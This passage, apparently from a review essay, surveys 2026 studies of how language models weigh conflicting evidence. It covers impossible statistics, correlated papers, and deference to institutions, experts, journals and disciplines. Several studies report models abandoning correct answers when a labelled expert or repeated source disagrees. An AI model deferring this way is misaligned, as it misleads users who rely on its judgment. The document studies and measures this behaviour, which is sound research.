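| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% |

The first three models gave the impossible interval almost no weight beyond what they gave the description of the method, which is how Pradhan and Goley think a rational reader should respond. The other three gave it partial credit. The stronger models therefore failed mostly in scenarios where spotting the problem takes specialist knowledge. That is still a concern for conflicts between fields, where the important errors are often ones only specialists would notice.

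### What a checklist changed

Pradhan and Goley also tried to fix the problem with instructions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Another prompt gave them a much more specific checklist, covering whether the precision suited the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known limits and whether the method suited the study. No real user could write such a list without already knowing what was wrong, so it tested the best that prompting might achieve.

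| Source Preference Index | Impossible statistics, before → after checklist | Valid statistics, before → after | Gap between valid and impossible, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
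| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |

The checklist lowered the weight of valid statistics in Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, slightly, GPT-5.4. It raised that weight in the other three models, and in Qwen and OLMo it also raised the weight of impossible statistics. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, so Pradhan and Goley's description of the result as blanket scepticism seems too harsh. GPT-5.4 came close to what a user would want, with a large drop for impossible statistics and a small one for valid ones. In the two Claude models, though, the extra caution also removed a good part of the influence of sound evidence.

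### What the probes found

Qwen and OLMo are open models, so Pradhan and Goley could also examine the numbers computed inside them as the chat was processed. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish two kinds of text using those numbers. If a probe trained on one scenario also works on another, the model probably represents the difference in a general way.

Probes distinguished suitable methods from out-of-place ones in a new scenario, with ranking scores of 83% for Qwen and 92% for OLMo. Probes for valid and impossible statistics scored only 52% and 56%, little better than guessing, but these scores rose to 87% and 88% when the models read the analyst's message on its own. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models track whether a text resembles sound analysis, and that the signal for bad numbers disappears when the models read several competing sources.

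Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. For messages read alone, the researchers counted a probe as successful even if it consistently got the answer backwards, as Qwen's probes did when moved between public health and the other scenarios. Some of the signal also remained in the chat, where a probe trained and tested on the retention scenario could pick out the impossible interval in OLMo almost perfectly. The models seem to lack one general signal that a set of numbers cannot be right, which may not be surprising because the three flaws are so different.

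### Methods from another field

Out-of-place methods gave the analyst very little influence on the models' estimates, but they still had some effect. When asked whom to rely on, OLMo chose the analyst 78% of the time if the analyst presented an out-of-place method with statistics, and 9% of the time if the analyst gave only a bare figure.

The analysts in both scenarios used real techniques that did not suit their questions. In the advertising scenario, the analyst fitted a structural equation model, which is common in psychology. In the disease scenario, the analyst used instrumental variables and difference-in-differences, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy or treatment. Neither is a natural way to find out how many people are ill this week, so there was good reason for the language models to discount the result.

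But they may have done so for a different reason. Terms for these methods rarely appear in texts about advertising returns or disease surveillance, and a model could be responding to that mismatch rather than to whether the method works. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that their probes may track whether the statistical terms suit the kind of study described.

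If unfamiliar vocabulary is part of the explanation, a model might give less weight to a method that is normal in one field when it appears in a debate that another field dominates. Suppose a district staggered its school start times because it had too few buses, and an economist used the bus timetable to estimate how start times affect marks. The design might be excellent, but its terminology would be rare in research on adolescent sleep. The idea that a model would discount the study is an untested inference from these results. A proper test would use methods that suit the question but rarely appear in the literature on it.

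### Complex abstracts

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, studied 99,277 articles that UK universities had submitted to a national research assessment in 2021. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini) scored each article's quality from its title and abstract, and the researchers averaged the scores. They compared both these averages and the scores from the assessment's experts with the abstract's reading difficulty. Their main measure of difficulty was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which rises with longer sentences and longer words.

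| Subject | Correlation of difficulty with ChatGPT's scores | Correlation with experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Agriculture | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Psychology | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Engineering | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Chemistry | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Public health | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Biological sciences | 0.11 | 0.01 |

ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with the difficulty of the abstract in 23 of 34 subjects, and the experts' scores did so in nine. The experts tended to give harder abstracts lower scores in modern languages (−0.16), philosophy (−0.11) and English (−0.11). In philosophy (0.21) and English (0.15), however, ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to abstracts with longer words.

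The table somewhat exaggerates the gap. The assessment's organizers destroyed the experts' scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article its department's average score, which weakens any correlation. They also tested 500 articles in each of six health and life science subjects using individual scores, though these were Thelwall's own estimates, not the assessment panel's. The gap was smaller there but still clear, at 0.33 against 0.12 in clinical medicine. Averaging does not easily explain the negative correlations in the humanities, because it should shrink a correlation towards zero, not reverse it.

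These correlations do not prove that difficult prose caused the higher scores. An abstract full of long technical words may describe a more careful method, and ChatGPT had only the title and abstract. The correlations also compare articles within a subject, so they do not show whether ChatGPT gives higher scores to subjects with denser prose, which would matter more when two fields disagree.

*How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) suggests where such a preference could come from, though it studied much smaller models. The researchers extracted features, which are internal patterns that each correspond to a recognizable concept, from two Gemma 2 models. Using a handful of these features, a simple classifier distinguished highly cited computer science papers from rarely cited ones with 65% to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Useful features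 included wording about methods, the names of fashionable technologies and, less clearly, academic style. The models therefore contain information that links style to citations, but the study did not test whether they use it to judge papers, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

### How many studies are ten papers worth?

The number of papers can mislead even if a reader judges every one of them correctly. Suppose *n* papers each estimate the same quantity with the same typical error σ, and the errors of any two papers have a correlation of ρ. The average of the estimates then has a variance of:

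σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of studies:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the decision analysts Clemen and Winkler with a formula for how much correlated papers are worth: n papers with a correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten papers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent papers.

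| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 papers | Worth of 100 papers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Here ρ is the correlation between the papers' errors, not their results, since ten papers may agree because they are all right. Their errors are correlated if they analyse the same data, use the same flawed questionnaire or fail to adjust for the same confounder. The upper limit, 1/ρ, generalises the earlier point that a second cohort study adds little if it has the same weakness as the first.

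A field that publishes a lot can outweigh a smaller field with better evidence. Suppose ten papers on later school start times draw on similar district records and find a gain of 4 marks, and the errors in their estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Three independent trials find no gain, and all 13 estimates are equally precise. A simple average gives a gain of 3.1 marks. But the ten papers carry only about as much information as 1.8 independent studies, and weighting them accordingly lowers the estimate to 1.5 marks. If the trials also answer the question more directly, even 1.5 is too high.

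Analysing an existing dataset is usually quicker than running a trial, so a field that relies on existing data can easily publish more papers than one that runs trials. A search system can make this imbalance worse. If it passes the ten most relevant documents to the model, most may come from the larger field, and the model may receive only one of the trials or none.

### One trial, two publications

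Two papers are most clearly dependent when they report on the same study. A large clinical trial often produces a main report and then papers on side effects, subgroups or longer follow-up. Systematic reviewers link these papers and treat them as one study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. A publication's study lineage is the study it comes from.

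One of their cases is the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The model first receives the main report of a trial, STRIVE. The two other papers are a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE. In one task, the model picks which paper would add independent evidence. In another, run in a fresh session, it receives the main report with one of the other papers and assesses how well they support the claim. As part of that assessment, it marks whether the added paper is independent corroboration.

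GPT-5.5 recognized the separate trial in all 10 attempts. But when it judged the combined evidence, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all 5 attempts, in effect counting the same trial twice. It did the same in two other cases, on asthma and kidney disease. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, showed the same contrast in two of the three cases and gave no valid answers on the combined evidence in the third.

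GPT-5.5 never counted literal copies of a paper as new evidence, but it had difficulty recognizing when papers with different titles and results were based on the same patients.

Part of this difficulty may come from the prompts. The recognition prompt explains that a follow-up report on the same trial is not independent, while the prompt for judging the combined evidence does not. GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent" to mean a separate publication. When Krishna and colleagues added a rule about papers from the same study, the error disappeared in all five attempts at the kidney disease case. Qwen3-4B kept making the error even with the rule.

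The researchers then tried a fuller instruction on two new cases, about early HIV treatment and lung cancer. They asked the models to group papers by trial before judging them, and included identifiers for each study in the prompt. In both cases, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 4 in 5 to 0 in 5, and the model still credited the separate trials every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B made the error in every attempt, with or without the instruction.

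These lineage results come from only five clinical cases, three in the original test and two in the test of the instruction. The repeated attempts show that a model answers consistently, but they do not add cases. The measure is yes-or-no, so it does not show how far the extra credit moved a model's conclusion. Krishna and colleagues cite other researchers who found that simple repetition can reverse a model's preference between two sources.

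Grouping papers that share data would be harder across fields. Papers from a registered trial can share its registration number, and GPT-5.5 had such numbers in the successful test. But an epidemiologist and an economist might analyse the same household survey without any common identifier, and a set of interviews seldom has one. A model would have to infer the overlap from the descriptions of the data.

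### When grouping goes too far

Models also differ in how much their choices depend on whether evidence is independent. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models invented disputes and varied, among other things, whether the reports rested on independent evidence. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol instead followed the sources' track records, switching sides whenever the researchers swapped those records. The disputes had no correct answer, so the differences do not show which model judged better.

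Shao and colleagues built a test that does have correct answers. A model receives six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt states how strongly errors are correlated among reports from the same source, so the exact probability of each answer can be calculated. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, as 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, as 1.3 at 0.6, and as one if the reports are always right or wrong together.

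The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases. Their probabilities had been almost exactly right without it, but were typically off by about 21 percentage points once it was added. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also did worse with the instruction when errors were independent, but did better when the reports were effectively copies.

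So a model that can already combine dependent reports may lose accuracy if given a blunt rule. But these prompts gave the correlation explicitly, which published studies almost never do. Counting dependent reports once works for two papers that report the same result from the same patients, but ten cohort studies from ten countries that share a confounder should count as more than one study and fewer than ten.

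## Deference to institutions and to whole fields

A reader who can't tell whether ten cohort studies share a confounder may judge them by who published them, which is easier to check. Accepting or discounting a claim because of its source is deference. An official who believes the late-start trial because economists ran it is deferring to a field, while one who believes it because the schools were randomly assigned to start late is judging the study, even though economists also like that design.

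### When deference is reasonable

Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that how much a claim's source should matter depends on what the reader can check. Anyone who can follow a proof can judge it without knowing who wrote it. But readers have to take most claims partly on trust, so the speaker's expertise, interests and reasons for speaking are evidence.

A published study's methods section describes the design, but it does not show how many other analyses the researchers tried and dropped. If dropping analyses this way is more common in one field than in another, a reader has some reason to trust the first field's papers less, even when they look just as careful. This reason is weaker when researchers registered their analysis in advance or shared their data.

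In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of each, what interests or biases each has, and how often each has been right. Goldman thinks the last of these, an expert's track record, may be the most useful. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse but can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted.

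Agreement among experts can be weaker evidence than it seems. If a guru's followers repeat whatever the guru says, they will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence either way (a Bayes factor of 1). The same would be true of a discipline whose members all took an assumption from one textbook and never tested it.

A discipline's name, which is not on Goldman's list, can stand in for a credential or a track record only where the discipline has a record on that kind of question. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2019) discusses experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, promoted large doses of vitamin C against cancer, but trials did not support this. Expertise may make such mistakes more likely. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI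 Systems* (2026) describes experts who recognize familiar surface features in an unfamiliar problem and confidently apply reasoning that works only in their own field.

Ballantyne also points out that many questions, such as whether schools should start later, need evidence and skills from several fields. A sleep researcher knows how an extra hour of sleep affects teenagers, an economist knows how to separate the effects of the timetable from those of family income, and a teacher knows how a later start affects homework. Each of them partly trespasses on the others' fields when answering the whole question, so telling a novice to trust the relevant field doesn't help.

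### Rankings of disciplines

In the 1830s the philosopher Auguste Comte put the sciences in a fixed order: mathematics, astronomy, physics, chemistry, biology, sociology. Each science studies more complicated things than the one before it and depends on that earlier science's results. Comte warned against confusing precision with certainty. A precise claim can be absurd, such as that the angles of a triangle add up to three right angles, and an imprecise one can be certain, such as that everyone will die. Even so, people often read his order as a ranking from hard to soft.

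Daniele Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, tested whether researchers in softer fields, who are thought to have fewer settled theories and methods to constrain them, find what they expect more often. Among 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis, the share reporting support for it was 70% in space science and 92% in psychology and psychiatry, with biology in between. Fanelli concluded that the fields differ by degree and that the social sciences are still sciences.

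A high share of positive results does not by itself make a field unreliable. Here are two invented fields, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm when a hypothesis is false:

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested hypotheses that are true | 96% | 10% |
| Chance of detecting a true one | 95% | 50% |
| Null results that reach print | All | 1 in 100 |
| Positive share of published papers | 91% | 91% |
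| Positive results that are correct | 99.8% | 53% |

Fanelli measured the share of papers that report support for their hypothesis. That share could be the same in a field where researchers test likely hypotheses and publish every result as in one where they test unlikely hypotheses and leave the failures unpublished.

A discipline's standing can also come from its own members. *The Superiority of Economists* (2015), by Marion Fourcade, Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan, cites a survey in which 77% of graduate students in elite American economics programmes agreed that economics is the most scientific social science. In another survey it cites, economics was the only field surveyed in which most professors disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is better than knowledge from a single discipline. The leading American political science journal also cited economics journals more than five times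 as often as the leading economics journal cited political science. These figures measure confidence and attention. An economist could argue that others cite economics because it is good, but citation counts can't settle whether that is true.

Researchers in lower-ranked fields sometimes accept the ranking. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), psychologists rated broadly worded conclusions from psychology as less generalizable than similar ones from biomedicine, with averages of 3.01 and 3.34. The two sets of conclusions differed, so the psychologists' ratings may have been accurate.

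Replication projects, in which researchers repeat published experiments, are a better guide to reliability. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports that 36% of replications found a significant effect again. *Evaluating Replicability of Laboratory Experiments in Economics* (Camerer et al., 2016) reports the same for 11 of 18 experiments. The odds of replication were therefore about 2.8 times as high for the economics findings as for the psychology findings. But within psychology, about 50% of cognitive studies and 25% of social ones replicated, so the odds were about 2.9 times as high for cognitive studies. Knowing the branch of psychology was thus about as informative as knowing whether a study was psychology or economics. The economics sample was also very small, and laboratory experiments are a small part of economics.

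Biology ranks above both in Comte's order of the sciences. Yet when Timothy Errington and colleagues repeated preclinical cancer experiments, the effects were typically 85% smaller than originally reported (*Investigating the Replicability of Preclinical Cancer Biology*, 2021).

A discipline's name can be weak evidence about a paper nobody has read, but it may be useless on a particular question. For example, choosing a discipline would not have settled the glyphosate dispute, because toxicologists were on both sides.

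### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Most experiments on deference in language models concern institutions and individual experts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. The tables described a fictional person, building or event, so the models could not rely on memory. The models first chose between the tables without any sources. The researchers then credited each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

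All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second and individuals last. Academic titles had only a weak effect. This much deference seems sensible, because the researchers matched each agency to its subject. For example, a civil registry might report a birth date, and it is probably a more reliable source for that than a stranger.

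Repetition reversed the preference. When a table from one social media account appeared twice against a single government table, the models switched to the account's answer, with an average shift of 30 points. The shift was 34 points when two accounts each supplied a table, but only 6 points when one table named both accounts as its sources. The models responded mainly to repetition, which by Goldman's reasoning adds no evidence, rather than to the presence of a second source, which may add some.

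Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility removed up to 79% of the repetition effect.

Schuster and colleagues made the models pick an answer without any reasoning. The largest model they tested was Qwen2.5 72B, from 2024. When the researchers allowed the answer "can't be answered", most models seldom used it, and 11 of the 13 kept the same ranking. None of the four source types is a discipline.

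### Experts who turn out to be wrong

Individual experts also influence models strongly. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that the same answers influenced models more when the prompt credited them to human experts than to friends or other language models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), four models switched from a correct answer to a named wrong one in 41.1% of cases when told that an expert had chosen the wrong one, compared with 12.5% when told that a majority had.

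A source's rank also affects how much a model defers to it. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models exam questions followed by one line, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. On one set of medical questions, a small DeepSeek model got 54% right on its own. A wrong answer from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, while one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6 points. A right answer from the physician raised its accuracy by 38.1 points.

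Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but the same figures could describe a model that has good reason to listen. Suppose the physician is right with probability *p*, and is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the model finds hard. The average change in accuracy is then:

38.1*p* − 35.6(1 − *p*)

This is positive whenever *p* is above about 48%, and physicians presumably do better than that on medical exams. The test measures how much the model defers, but to show that it defers too much, the researchers would have had to report how often such physicians are right.

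Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models the evidence as well, so they had less need to rely on another's opinion. The test contains 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, nearly all with a text that settles the answer. After the model answered, another assistant disagreed without giving a reason. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when that assistant was anonymous, and 16.9% when the prompt described it as a specialist in the domain.

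Changing one's mind can also correct mistakes. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *h* the rate at which the model abandons right answers and *b* the rate at which it abandons wrong ones, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

Accuracy rises only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *b* is its chance of abandoning a wrong answer, and *h* is its chance of abandoning a right one. A model that starts at 90% accuracy must therefore be more than nine times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. All five models in the main test fell below their thresholds and lost between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points of accuracy. Of four newer models tested on a smaller set of questions, only Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded its threshold.

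The bar is so high because the second assistant always contradicts the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, this "specialist" is right only 10% of the time, unlike a real specialist. The effect of the label alone is a fairer measure. When an anonymous assistant and a specialist gave identical arguments, three older models changed their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often for the specialist, and four newer models did so 2.0 points more often on average. The newer models may therefore defer less, although Tang and Lin tested them in a separate run.

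In the tests by Tang and Lin and by Mammen and colleagues, the expert's field always matches the question, so neither test can show whether a model that follows a physician on medicine would follow a physicist just as readily.

### Prestige in peer review

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, defers to institutions when judging research papers. They had it act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, four in physical science, three in biological science and three in social science. They replaced each paper's authors with one invented name and one of four real affiliations, which were Harvard, Stanford and a little-known public university in the same state as each.

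Across 402,500 responses, the less prestigious affiliations lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The share of reviews recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. The editor's scores fell in all three areas, by 0.5% in physical science, 1.1% in biological science and 1.7% in social science. The larger drop in social science could come from the particular papers, since each area had only three or four.

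Howell and colleagues call the penalty bias because each paper's text was identical across affiliations. Affiliation might still be a clue to whether a laboratory did what it reports, which the text does not show. It was no use as a clue here because the researchers assigned affiliations at random, but the model had no information about that. Even so, the penalty may rest on wrong associations with prestige. When the researchers asked a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write CVs for the same invented authors, it gave tenure far more often to those at prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones.

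A journal's name may influence language models more than a university's. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate applicants from 0 to 10 for jobs, grants and similar awards. Applicants who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points higher than otherwise identical ones who had published in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a small journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. A degree from MIT instead of the University of Guayaquil raised scores by 0.34 points.

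Getting into *Nature* is hard, so some difference in scores is fair. But the two journals' names also point to different subjects. Neutrosophic logic is a little-used extension of fuzzy logic, and a model might give lower scores to anyone who works on it. If so, part of the 1.94-point difference is deference to a field, and the experiment cannot separate that part from the rest.

Howell and colleagues always gave the model a paper's actual field. Their audit therefore compares universities within fields and does not show whether the same paper would score differently if it were labeled economics instead of psychology.

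### The same argument from two sources

A model's response to a source can also depend on what the source is arguing. Loi ran a preregistered study, with its plan fixed in advance, on political arguments about American AI policy, German government debt and Swiss nuclear power. Each topic had two texts taking opposite sides. Five chat models and one automated evaluator rated the strength of each text when it was attributed to different sources, producing 2,976 usable ratings. Loi highlights a result from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy on a scale from 0 to 1.

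| GPT-6 Sol's average rating | Credited to CODEPINK | Credited to College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.02 |

The gap between the two groups' ratings changes by 0.30 from one text to the other. A simple preference for College Republicans can't explain this, because that group would then have had the same lead on both texts. Nor can one text being better than the other, because both groups' ratings would then have risen together. The two effects combined would also have left the gap unchanged.

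The effect was not universal. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had a change of more than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and the automated evaluator stayed below 0.05 in all their comparisons. The study included no ratings without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK lost points or College Republicans gained them.

Loi suggests that the models rated the national-security argument lower because it seemed unlikely to come from CODEPINK, an anti-war group. Some of the models' written explanations fit this, but Loi read explanations for only five pairs of sources and chose those pairs after collecting the data. The mismatch may be a reasonable ground for doubting that CODEPINK wrote the text, but the task was to rate how strong the argument was.

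An unexpected source can also make a claim more credible, because people seldom argue against their own side without a reason. In an earlier, exploratory set of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of one argument and raised its rating of another because the position did not fit the speaker's party or ideology. Its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when the speaker was a Social Democrat, and its rating of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the speaker was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. Loi then proposes norms for when a source should count.

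Disciplines might have a similar effect. A model could give less weight to a statistical argument from an anthropologist and to an interpretive one from an economist. Averaging the results for both arguments would then show no preference for either field, even though the model had deferred every time.

### What nobody has tested

A direct test of field deference would keep the study the same and change only the discipline named in the prompt. No such experiment seems to exist as of late 2026, at least among preprints on AI, where most of this research first appears.

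Models clearly respond to labels in the experiments on institutions, experts and political groups, so it is plausible that they also respond to the names of disciplines. These experiments cannot show which disciplines models would favor or by how much. For example, a model's preference for civil registries over strangers does not predict how it would weigh a sociologist's claim against a physicist's.

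In the closest study, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, obscure and deliberately meaningless statements credited to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had rated such statements as more credible from a scientist, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Each model answered once as itself and once in the role of a human participant, for a total of 12 comparisons. The models rated the spiritual leader as more credible in ten of these, and the other two were practically ties. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models rated the scientist as more credible in ten, mostly because their ratings for the spiritual leader fell. As in Loi's study, the ratings depended on how well the source suited the content.

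There were only two statements of each kind, and a scientist and a spiritual leader differ much more than two disciplines do. Still, the result suggests that models may not apply a single ranking of fields to everything.

A second experiment by Guan tests how much expertise in one subject raises a person's credibility on others. In a fictional village, one person has correctly forecast the river level in 18 weeks out of 20, and another in 10. Each then explains other events, for example by attributing a recurring fever either to conditions in the goat pens or to spirits. The table shows how many more points out of 100 a claim received when the better forecaster made it.

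| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Guan emphasizes that the record hardly carried over to spiritual claims. The middle column is more relevant to disputes between sciences. Forecasting a river does not qualify anyone to explain a fever, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the forecaster about as much extra credit for claims about natural causes as for the next river forecast. Some credit is reasonable, because a careful observer of rivers may be careful about other things. Full credit seems to overlook that the forecaster is one of Ballantyne's trespassers, judging a question outside their expertise. Llama was the only model that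 mostly limited the credit to rivers.

Models also gave less extra credit on natural causes to a forecaster who claimed to hear from a river spirit than to one who read a marked post in the water. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen, a forecaster who relied on an intuitive sense of the river lost at least as much of that credit as the one who cited a spirit. Those two models may have been reacting to the lack of a checkable method, which is much closer to judging the work than to judging its field.

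Scores for real papers also differ by topic. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals on a four-point scale. Given titles and abstracts, GPT-OSS-120B scored articles in *Viruses* 2.69 on average and articles in *Healthcare* 2.26. Words such as "virus", "gene" and "mice" were more common in the half of articles it scored higher, while "questionnaire", "patients" and "students" were more common in the other half. This nearly reverses the medical evidence hierarchy, which ranks studies of patients above studies of mice. However, the models were scoring originality and significance as well as rigour.

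Thelwall could not rule out that the virus papers really were better, because there were no expert scores for the same articles. But the second model, Gemma 3 27B, gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did. The two sets of scores cannot both be right, so at least one model favours some topics for reasons other than quality.

Leaving out the name of the field would not remove such differences. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) notes that models' scores vary by field even when the prompt does not state it, presumably because the text reveals it. In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2024) scored 117,650 articles from 26 fields with GPT-4o-mini and advised users to adjust the scores for field. The adjustment makes sense for ranking papers within a field, but it would not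 help a reader choosing between an economics paper and a psychology paper, because it removes real differences in quality between fields along with any bias.

Models may also be better judges of some fields than of others. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), Qwen 3.8 Max's assessments of papers correlated with the reference values at 0.78 in physics and 0.31 in medicine. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro did best in finance and worst in physics. A model that judges medical papers poorly could give a sound trial too little weight even if it had no preference for physics. A user who saw only its conclusion would find it hard to tell poor judgment from such a preference.

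## How models treat qualitative and theoretical findings

A language model may leave the school interviews out of its answer because it misread them, because it gave them too little weight, or because they have no bearing on exam marks. A user needs some idea of what interviews can establish to tell which of these is the reason. The same is true of theories such as the body-clock model.

### What interviews and fieldwork can establish

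One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. If teachers at a late-starting school describe how sports practice moved into the evening and displaced homework, and the school's timetables match their account, then this happened at that school, whatever the average effect elsewhere. Interviews at a modest number of schools will also reveal most processes that are fairly common. If lost homework is a problem at one school in ten, researchers who visit 20 schools at random have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of visiting at least one where it happens. But if they find it at two of the 20, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

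Fieldwork can also explain why an intervention failed. In the VOICE trial, 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe received HIV-prevention pills, a vaginal gel or a placebo, and none of the products clearly reduced infections. The women reported using about 90% of their doses, but researchers found the drug in 30% or fewer of the blood samples from women assigned to it, which showed that few had used the products. In interviews with Ariane van der Straten and colleagues (2014), participants in Johannesburg gave reasons such as side effects and the fear that anyone who saw the pills would assume they had HIV.

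Suppose a pill prevents 70% of infections in women who take it, and 30% of the women in the trial take it. The trial would then find about 21% fewer infections, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. So the result is strong evidence about offering the products in those places but weak evidence about how well the drug works when taken.

Interviews can reveal that a survey measured the wrong thing. For *Making Ends Meet* (1997), Kathryn Edin and Laura Lein interviewed 379 low-income single mothers in four American cities. Among those on welfare, benefits covered only about three-fifths of their spending, and nearly all made up the difference with unreported work or help from family and friends. A survey of declared income would have missed that money, however large its sample.

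A qualitative finding should change a statistical conclusion when it undermines an assumption behind the statistics, such as that the women took the pills, and would be surprising if that assumption were true. Pupils would probably say that they like sleeping later whether or not their marks improve, so those interviews have a Bayes factor near 1. But if head teachers at several late-starting schools separately mention that the district hired extra maths teachers in the same year, readers should trust the cohort's estimate less, although they could not work out the corrected estimate from the interviews.

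### What a theory can establish

A theory can rule out a result if its assumptions hold. Suppose an exam board gives the top grade to the best 10% of pupils every year. A later school start nationwide then cannot raise the share of top grades, however much more pupils learn, so an unchanged share is not evidence that later starts failed.

Theories also link otherwise unrelated findings. Newton's theory of gravity connected tides, falling objects and the orbits of planets, so a good test in one area was evidence about the others.

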